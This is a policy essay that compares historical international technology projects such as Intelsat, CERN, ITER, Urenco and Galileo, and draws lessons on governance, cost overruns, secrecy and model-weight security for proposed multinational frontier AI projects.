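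The partnership would then have to choose how its members could use a model. Members could send requests to a central system and get answers without receiving the weights, much as Urenco's customers operate centrifuges they may not open. The partnership could instead give the weights to licensed organisations in each country, which would be faster and let them adapt the model. But each licence would create another place from which someone could steal the whole model.

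A successful partnership would replace perhaps four frontier developers with one. Belfield concedes that this could reduce experimentation and make the project more bureaucratic. He wants Congress and the courts to oversee it. This oversight would help Americans more than the citizens of allied countries, whose parliaments would have no authority over the project.

He excludes China because of the risk of espionage. He thinks China would fear an allied project less than a purely American one, because it would be hard to persuade several governments to join a surprise attack. The partnership could also share edited risk assessments or allow inspections. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is racing towards superintelligence, and argue that the United States could provoke it to start by racing. They think joint safety research might succeed even if more ambitious cooperation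 failed.

The financial argument for the partnership also depends on how much computing power frontier models need. Belfield assumed growth in computing power would remain a major source of progress, and thought a training run of 10²⁹ operations was possible by 2030. He said the case would be much weaker if better methods reduced the need for computing power. Training methods have become more efficient, but the largest companies are still spending heavily on data centres.

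### Projects without the United States or China

Governments outside the two leading AI powers gained a new reason to consider their own project on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic took its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline three days after releasing them. Anthropic was acting on an order from the US Commerce Department, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). The Associated Press called the export controls the US government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models (*Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

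The order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

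The policy analyst Anton Leicht took the episode as a warning, arguing in *The Moonshot* (2026) that the US government had cut off its allies without seriously considering the effect on them. Within days he qualified the point on the 80,000 Hours podcast, calling the episode a red herring because American customers had lost access too. It is good evidence that the US government can withdraw a model overnight, but not that it will favour American companies over foreign ones.

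Leicht's "moonshot" would cost about $500 billion over four years. The EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders. Britain, Japan and South Korea could contribute a great deal, but he doubts they would risk their security ties with the United States. Members would pay their full contribution on the first day and could not get it back if they left.

The money would fund a laboratory organised like a private AI company. Each government would appoint one representative, or "czar", and deal with the laboratory only through that person. This would protect the researchers from the kind of interference that slowed ITER. It would also give control of a very powerful technology to managers whom the governments could neither easily direct nor punish by withholding money.

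At $125 billion a year, the project would be small by American standards. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) expects five American technology companies to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, and concludes that no coalition of middle powers can match that spending. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because those companies also build data centres to serve their customers. The project would still need about 3 million of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, about thirty times as many as the European Commission first planned for a single gigafactory.

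The American government could block chip exports to the laboratory. It could also deny the laboratory's programmers the AI coding tools that their competitors use, impose tariffs or stop sharing intelligence. Leicht proposes countering these threats by using as leverage the machines and parts that American chip companies buy from ASML and suppliers in Japan and South Korea. He also suspects that Washington might not take the project seriously until the chips arrived.

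He does not expect governments to try. He told 80,000 Hours that no finance ministry would happily pay for a project with no clear source of income and so many political risks. According to Reed (2026), who interviewed him, every six months of delay would also add about $100 billion to the price.

A cheaper option would be for the organisation to stay a few months behind the frontier and publish its models. Leicht objects that a laboratory doing all its own research would save little by staying behind, while one that copied American models would depend on continued access to them. Publication would also give terrorists and hostile states each dangerous capability a few months after it first appeared.

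Other plans rely on finding cheaper methods. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) proposes that "bridge powers" share the first, most general stage of training and concentrate their research where size matters less. They could then sell reliable AI to industries that need control over their tools. The blueprint cites CERN and Airbus as precedents. Airbus is a better precedent for this plan than for Leicht's, because Airbus had to win customers, whereas Leicht says governments should treat an AGI project like a warplane, which they buy without expecting a profit.

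*Capability club*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, suggests that the EU lead a group with Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. The group would fund research into alternative kinds of AI and share the results with poorer countries. Members could use one another's computers, and outsiders would pay for time in the EU's gigafactories. The paper proposes leaving regulation until later because most members care more about innovation. The plan relies on sites that nobody has built yet, and it lacks rules for voting or dividing costs.

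If better methods keep reducing the computing power a frontier model requires, a new laboratory could manage with fewer chips for its final training runs than Leicht assumes. It would still have to discover the methods that American companies keep secret, and need many chips for experiments. If the bet on new methods failed, the members would have spent their money and would still need American or Chinese models.

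Some researchers think middle powers should not compete at the frontier. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that they should concentrate on adopting advanced AI well in their governments and economies. Liu (2026) favours partnerships based on complementary strengths over an independence that middle powers cannot achieve. Leicht's own first choice is for allies to provide sites and power for American companies' data centres in return for guaranteed access to the models. Such a contract would cost far less than a new laboratory, but a company could not provide the promised access if the US government forbade it.

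guywj, replying to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, proposes that middle powers first form a coalition as an intermediate step. They would bargain jointly for access, using assets such as Dutch chip-making machines, Korean memory chips and Canadian energy. On its own, the Netherlands has gained little influence from ASML, which makes the Dutch machines, because the United States can retaliate over trade, finance and defence. A coalition might resist that pressure better, although the United States could still tempt members away one at a time. If it did, the governments would find out before spending $500 billion on a laboratory that they could not stay united.

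## Which explanations of success and failure fit the cases, and which apply to AI

Most proposals for an international AI project rely on one or two historical models, and it is easy to credit a model's success to whichever feature supports the proposal. Comparing all eight cases makes that harder. The table lists each case's founding terms and its results on the four tests.

| | Intelsat | Inmarsat | Europa | Airbus | CERN | ITER | Urenco | Galileo |
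|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joined | US and allies, then many others | 28 states from both Cold War blocs | Six European states and Australia | French and German firms, then Spanish and British | Twelve European states | Six countries and Euratom | Three governments | EU and its members |
| Votes | By use; US majority until 1973 | By use; 25% limit | Governments negotiated | Shared between partner firms | One each | Unanimity in practice | Unanimity | Consensus on the first board |
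| Payment | Cash | Cash | National rocket stages | Public loans and work shares | Cash | Mostly parts | Owners' capital | Private money planned, public money used |
| Manager and builders | COMSAT; best bids | Council; could lease satellites | Each government | Airbus; national factories | Own staff; low bids | Central staff; seven agencies | Joint company | Six temporary bodies; ESA |
| Use of results | Free to members, for the shared system | Contractors keep inventions | Each country guards its stage | Partners keep their know-how | Open publication | Licences between members | Secret; black boxes | Public system; free signal |
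| Change or exit | Interim deal until 1973 | Private since 1999 | New deals until closure in 1973 | Ordinary company since 2001 | One to two years' notice | No expulsion; leavers still pay | No exit for ten years | Concession dropped in 2007 |
| Did it work? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Unfinished | Yes | Yes |
| On time and budget? | About two years late | No clear record | Budget up almost fourfold | No clear record | Collider 18% over and years late | Start 18 years late | Mixed | Eight years late; cost up two-thirds |
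| Political aims met? | Largely, for the US | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, but without private money |
| Dangerous knowledge controlled? | Rockets stayed out | Little shared | Closely guarded, at a cost | Barely an issue | Barely an issue | Barely an issue | No | Barely an issue |

Six of the eight technologies work, so a feature that the successes share may be common among such projects without having caused the success. Comparisons between similar projects are more useful, such as Europa with Ariane, ITER with CERN, and Galileo before and after 2007.

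### How much overrun is normal

A cost overrun is weak evidence against international projects, because nearly all large projects have one. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) reports that nine out of ten megaprojects, which typically cost a billion dollars or more, go over budget. Private projects overrun too, and the record has not improved in 70 years. The average overrun is 20.4 per cent for roads and 44.7 per cent for railways. CERN's collider overran by 18 per cent, slightly less than the average road. Galileo's estimate had grown by 68 per cent by 2008, which is worse than the average railway but not extraordinary, unlike the overruns on Europa and ITER.

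Delay alone probably doesn't explain ITER's costs. In major construction projects, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that each extra year goes with about 4.64 percentage points of additional overrun. ITER's start has slipped by 18 years:

18 × 4.64 ≈ 84 per cent

ITER's official cost estimate has grown about fivefold. A trend from ordinary construction is unreliable when extended over 18 years, but the gap between that trend and ITER's cost growth is large enough that causes specific to ITER could explain much of it.

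Dividing a project among countries raises its cost. The National Audit Office's *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001) compares British officials' cost estimates for five joint development programmes with those for the national alternatives. The results roughly follow the square-root rule that defence economists use.

| Partners | Joint cost as a percentage of the national cost | Square-root rule |
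|---|---|---|
| 2 | 141 and 143 | 141 |
| 3 | 161 and 179 | 173 |
| 4 | 196 | 200 |

These are estimates from the time of approval, not final costs, and officials may have used the same rule of thumb to make them. When the auditors also asked programme managers about later cost increases, the managers attributed £145 million of a net £1.3 billion development overrun to cooperation. That is 11 per cent, although the auditors' text gives 2 per cent. Even 11 per cent is low, given that managers had good reason to blame foreign partners. Cooperation seems to add a fairly predictable cost at the start but to cause few of the later unexpected increases. The number of governments involved is therefore not a good enough explanation for Europa and ITER.

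### Leaders, founders and provisional deals

The United States dominated Intelsat, and France paid for nearly two-thirds of Ariane and directed its development. In both, the leading country could settle arguments that a committee might have prolonged. But no member dominated CERN, Urenco or Inmarsat, and Airbus began as an even split between French and German partners. Paying the largest share was also not enough to give a member control. Europe covers nearly half of ITER's costs, and Britain initially covered a third of Europa's, but neither could give orders to the other members' contractors.

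Research on institutional design explains why large payers want control better than it shows whether their control works. Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, expects powerful states to demand extra rights before they pay a disproportionate share. British officials used similar reasoning on TRACER, an armoured vehicle they were developing with the United States. Britain wanted 316 vehicles and the Americans at least 1,000, but the National Audit Office reports that Britain paid half of the early costs to keep equal influence.

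Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *Rational Design*, checked predictions about how states design institutions against eight case studies. Nearly 70 per cent of the findings strongly supported the predictions, and about 11 per cent strongly contradicted them. But only one study tested the prediction that larger contributors get more control, and it gave only qualified support. Duffield (2003), in *The Limits of 'Rational Design'*, objects that the framework neglects power and explains the design of institutions without examining their effects. The framework can help explain why the United States got 61 per cent of the votes in Intelsat, but it does not address whether that share of the votes improved the satellites.

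The idea that small founding groups succeed fits Urenco, which had three governments, and Intelsat, whose founders kept the United Nations out of the talks. It doesn't fit the FCAS fighter, which collapsed with three governments, or CERN and Inmarsat, which worked with 12 and 28 founding states. Hartley and Braddon found no evidence that extra partners lengthen development. A smaller group can probably sign a treaty sooner and build more cheaply, but its size does not make the technology much more likely to work.

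Provisional terms are too common to explain an unusual success. Koremenos studied a random sample of United Nations treaties, and more than 80 per cent of the economic agreements in it had an end date. In a separate project by Koremenos and colleagues, five case studies tested whether states choose more flexible terms when the future is uncertain, and all five found that they do. This explains why states choose such terms, but not the result.

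Intelsat's rules were provisional, but one manager, COMSAT, ran its satellites for about 15 years. The European Commission, by contrast, handed Galileo's management or technical support to six temporary bodies in about seven years. It is safer for members to postpone decisions about votes than decisions about who is in charge.

### Cash, parts and a single technical authority

Intelsat and CERN collected cash and mostly bought from the best or cheapest bidder. Europa and ITER took parts from each country and did far worse. Airbus and the detectors of CERN's collider do not fit this pattern. Airbus's partners kept fixed shares of the work for decades, and research institutes built the detectors mostly from parts they had made themselves. Paying in cash also did not guarantee that suppliers had to compete. Public bodies paid cash for Galileo's development, but the contractors' joint venture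 still chose suppliers to spread the work around.

The evidence that work shares raise costs is stronger than the evidence that they cause failure. Governments split up work to match their payments and open extra production lines to protect jobs. Consultants to the National Audit Office estimated that the cost of each unit can fall by up to 10 per cent when output doubles, and that joint defence programmes achieve only about half the savings that national ones do.

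A country that changes its mind can also hurt its partners. In 1993 Germany cut its order for COBRA, a joint radar system, from 28 radars to 5. The cut would have raised the price of each radar by 25 per cent, and the partners lost 42 months renegotiating the programme.

Airbus and Europa differed in whether a central body could order a change to the whole design. Airbus Industrie could, as could COMSAT at Intelsat, CERN's management and the French space agency on Ariane. Europa's secretariat could not, and neither could ITER's central management before 2015. Galileo worked better after one public body took the lead. Urenco also fits this pattern, because the company runs its own plants and the governments' vetoes mostly concern security.

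This explanation fits the most cases, but it may be circular, because people tend to judge whether anyone was in charge by whether the project succeeded. Lall tests it more independently in *Beyond Institutional Design*, using data on 53 international organisations. Donor governments had rated their performance, and Lall surveyed the organisations' officials on how far they could set policy without interference from member states.

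Organisations with more freedom in practice performed better. The freedom their formal rules gave them had no significant relationship with performance, or even with their freedom in practice. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, for example, can take most decisions by majority, but its governing bodies almost always wait for consensus, as ITER's Council did.

Good performance may also lead governments to grant more freedom. Lall tried to account for this with a statistical method based on how technical each organisation's work is, and the result held. The organisations Lall studied mostly provide aid or services and do not build new machines, so the evidence supports the pattern in the eight cases but does not prove it.

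Authority does not guarantee good decisions, either. COMSAT gave its own laboratories unnecessary work, according to one of its former negotiators. ESA controlled Galileo's early design with almost no supervision, and development cost nearly twice as much as planned. The successful managers had the authority to change the design but also answered to someone who could refuse them money.

### Customers, rivals and secrets

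Proven demand explains who will finance a project better than it explains whether the engineering will succeed. Urenco can raise private money for new plants because its customers sign long contracts first. Intelsat had existing telephone traffic and an early order from NASA. Galileo's investors had neither existing traffic nor an early order and withdrew, but the system worked once the public paid for it. CERN has also succeeded without paying customers, and Airbus went eight years before its breakthrough order, while governments carried much of the risk.

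A forecast of demand is less reliable than a contract. The average railway in Flyvbjerg's data attracts about half the predicted traffic. Private investors, like governments, trust forecasts that are too optimistic. The company that built the Channel Tunnel told investors to allow 10 per cent for unforeseen construction costs, but the overrun was 80 per cent and revenue was half the forecast.

Protection from competition is the explanation with the weakest support. It fits early Intelsat, whose members had to consult it before launching rival satellites, and which kept a near-monopoly for over a decade. But Airbus competed with Boeing from the start, although with subsidised loans, and Urenco competes with Rosatom. Intelsat's protection also failed once the American government stopped supporting it and cables became a cheaper substitute. The protection helped Intelsat keep one price worldwide,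 but it also gave members a reason to obstruct better services.

Strict limits on shared knowledge do more to explain why governments join these organisations than why the organisations succeed. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany probably would not have pooled their centrifuge work without such limits. But Urenco's limits did not stop Khan, and secrecy between Europa's national teams made it harder to match the rocket's stages. Galileo's manufacturers compromised by using ESA as an intermediary. That requires a central authority the partners trust, so this explanation depends partly on the previous one.

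### What eight cases cannot settle

Seven explanations, each either present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, so eight cases cannot separate them, even if everyone agreed on how to classify each case. Several causes also tend to occur together. Governments that insist on making parts at home usually also resist a strong central manager, so Europa and ITER had both problems.

Technical experience may explain as much as any feature of the treaties. CERN had built accelerators for forty years before the collider, and Hughes had already built working satellites of the type Intelsat first used. The people making Europa's upper stages, Galileo's clocks and ITER's reactor had much less experience with that kind of technology. Ariane's engineers gained a single manager and ten years of practice, so nobody can say how much each contributed to its success.

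The sample is also biased towards famous cases, because people mostly forget the negotiations that failed. Koremenos and colleagues warn of a similar bias in their own case studies, whose authors mostly covered the predictions they found relevant. The eight cases can cast doubt on a claim that some feature is necessary or sufficient, but they are much less useful for predicting how a new organisation will do.

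### How AI differs from the earlier technologies

**Private leadership.** American public agencies developed much of the early satellite technology, and the US government controlled the only Western rockets that could launch satellites. In AI, by contrast, private companies employ most of the leading developers and own almost all of the chips. Forethought argues that governments may still become more involved because of AI's energy needs, military importance and safety risks. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield argues for a partnership because nationalising the companies would cost trillions of dollars or face strong legal opposition.

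COMSAT was also a private company, so private management is not the obstacle. But Congress created COMSAT for the shared system, whereas an AI company would bring its own models, customers and shareholders. The company could do its best work outside the joint project unless the contract prevented that.

**Spending.** In 1964 COMSAT's first share sale raised about $196 million, almost the whole planned cost of Intelsat. Today a single company's spending plans exceed those of the public projects. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, November 2026). Leicht's proposed laboratory would cost $500 billion, and the public contribution to all of Europe's gigafactories is at most €10 billion.

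Belfield argued in September 2024 that rising costs would favour a joint project, because investments of hundreds of billions would force even the largest companies to bet their future on AI. Anthropic's commitments weaken the claim that companies would hesitate. They don't prove that companies can sustain the spending, however. The $895 billion equals about 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion:

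895 ÷ (4 × 17) ≈ 13

The company is counting on much more growth. If private investment collapsed, governments could buy chips and hire researchers more cheaply, but it would be strange to found an organisation that depends on such a collapse.

**Pace.** METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. Two years, the time it took to negotiate Intelsat's interim agreements, would allow almost seven doublings:

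2^(24 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 100

At that rate, if AI systems could handle one-hour tasks at the start of the talks, they could handle 100-hour tasks by the end. The trend may not last, and performance on such tests does not translate directly into economic or military power. But there has already been a similar increase since von der Leyen announced the gigafactories. In March 2025, a month after her announcement, AI systems could handle tasks of about an hour. They can now handle tasks of up to 27 hours on a newer, harder test set, and the gigafactory tender is still open.

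Supporters of a treaty answer that governments can start with interim terms and let managers adjust the technical details. Forethought points out that American officials had given little thought to Intelsat's form when its two years of negotiation began, so better preparation might save time. These measures help more with signing an agreement than with building anything. Leicht has estimated that every six months of delay would add $100 billion to the price of his laboratory, or $200 billion a year. That is almost nine times the $23 billion a year that Flyvbjerg's construction trend would give for a project of the same size. Leicht's figure is a rough guess, but delay plausibly costs more when competitors keep moving ahead.

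**Copying.** Khan took knowledge about centrifuges, but Pakistan still needed years to build the machines. Someone who steals model weights has the finished model and needs only computers to run it. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, the lowest that would probably stop criminal groups and insiders. A joint project could keep the weights in a few guarded buildings and let members use the model without receiving a copy. Rapid progress also makes a stolen model obsolete sooner, but that helps little if the model can already help someone carry out a serious attack.

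**Military value.** Armed forces built separate satellites for secret traffic, so they could leave most of Intelsat alone. American export rules still made it hard for Intelsat to obtain some technical information. Governments cannot separate the military and civilian uses of AI as easily, because the same model may write business software, find security flaws and help plan a battle.

Forethought suggests limiting full access to a few close allies, perhaps the Five Eyes countries, and offering others less. It also hopes that AI could help monitor how members use the models, or that AI will turn out to favour defence over attack. Urenco is a more relevant precedent here than Intelsat. The three governments behind it have shared a technology with military uses for more than fifty years, but they could not keep it secret.

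The United States relies on its allies for AI chips, but it needed none of their technology to build satellites. Belfield observes that for many of the steps in making AI chips, only one to three companies in the world can do the work, whereas each item on the international control list for nuclear suppliers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Belfield thinks allies would much rather join an American project, but could make a rival one competitive by withholding chips from the United States. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military protection, which makes any threat to do so less credible.

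### Which explanations still hold

**A single technical authority** matters even more when a project has to respond to new methods every few months. Shared computing needs it least, because one gigafactory can run well even if another does not, though someone still has to reserve large blocks of chips for demanding work. A research laboratory needs it more. If each government behind EFAI keeps control of its own machines, the director will be responsible for a project they cannot direct, as ITER's early managers were.

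A sole developer would need strong management to compete, but strong management could defeat its political purpose. COMSAT's partners complained when it ignored them, and the worst they risked was an unsuitable satellite. Managers who controlled the only superintelligent AI could do far more harm with the same freedom. Lall's finding that organisations perform better without government interference comes from bodies that pose no comparable danger, so it would be a mistake to use it to argue for leaving such managers alone.

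**Cash and competitive contracts** also remain useful, but competition will be harder to arrange because few companies supply advanced chips and few can train a leading model. The EU lost its bargaining power over Galileo when the last two bidders merged, and an organisation that hired one AI developer for several years could lose its bargaining power too. Its members might learn too little to replace the developer, especially if the developer kept its methods secret.

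In-kind payment could work better for shared computing than it did for ITER, because an hour on one computer can often replace an hour on another. A reactor cannot use a spare magnet in place of a missing vessel sector. Very large training runs are an exception because they need many closely connected chips at once. A laboratory also needs cash for salaries. If several countries each developed a different part of one model, the project could repeat the Europa rocket's problems with matching its stages.

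**Committed customers** matter most for shared computing, because its builders hope to recover their investment. AI has plenty of paying users, but they may prefer an American cloud company. Public contracts reduce that risk only for the capacity they cover. A laboratory doing early research should not depend on sales, because it would then have to choose projects that make money quickly.

Customers would certainly want a sole developer's models, but its founders might need to delay a release for safety, and large debts would make that harder. Governments that want a developer to be able to delay a release should be prepared to cover the cost.

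**A small founding group with provisional terms** can start sooner, which makes it more attractive as AI speeds up. It suits a research laboratory, where latecomers lose little and members can correct a bad rule. The argument for it is much weaker for a sole developer than it was for Intelsat, where the Europeans accepted American control in 1964 because they expected to bargain from a stronger position later. If AI increases the leader's advantage, its allies will be in a weaker bargaining position when the provisional terms expire. They would therefore need firm rights from the first day, which would take longer to negotiate.

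A small group may also leave out the country whose behaviour matters most. Koremenos and colleagues expected states to restrict membership when they feared cheating, but all three case studies that tested this found otherwise. One reason is that keeping a polluter out of a river treaty does not reduce its pollution. Likewise, a project that excludes China can give its members a better model, but it cannot slow a Chinese programme unless it has a way to bargain with China.

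**Limits on shared knowledge** are hard to avoid if a model is dangerous, despite Urenco's poor record. For shared computing, they mainly mean keeping each customer's data and models separate. A laboratory can publish most of its work if it decides in advance who may hold back a risky result. Restricting everything would hurt its research, because scientists could not check one another's findings or easily recruit colleagues from abroad.

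Secrecy would be part of a sole developer's purpose, because rivals could overtake it if they stole its model weights. But a government that can only send questions to a model cannot easily check what the developer has trained it to do. The members would therefore need trusted inspectors with much deeper access, and each inspector would add to the risk of a leak.
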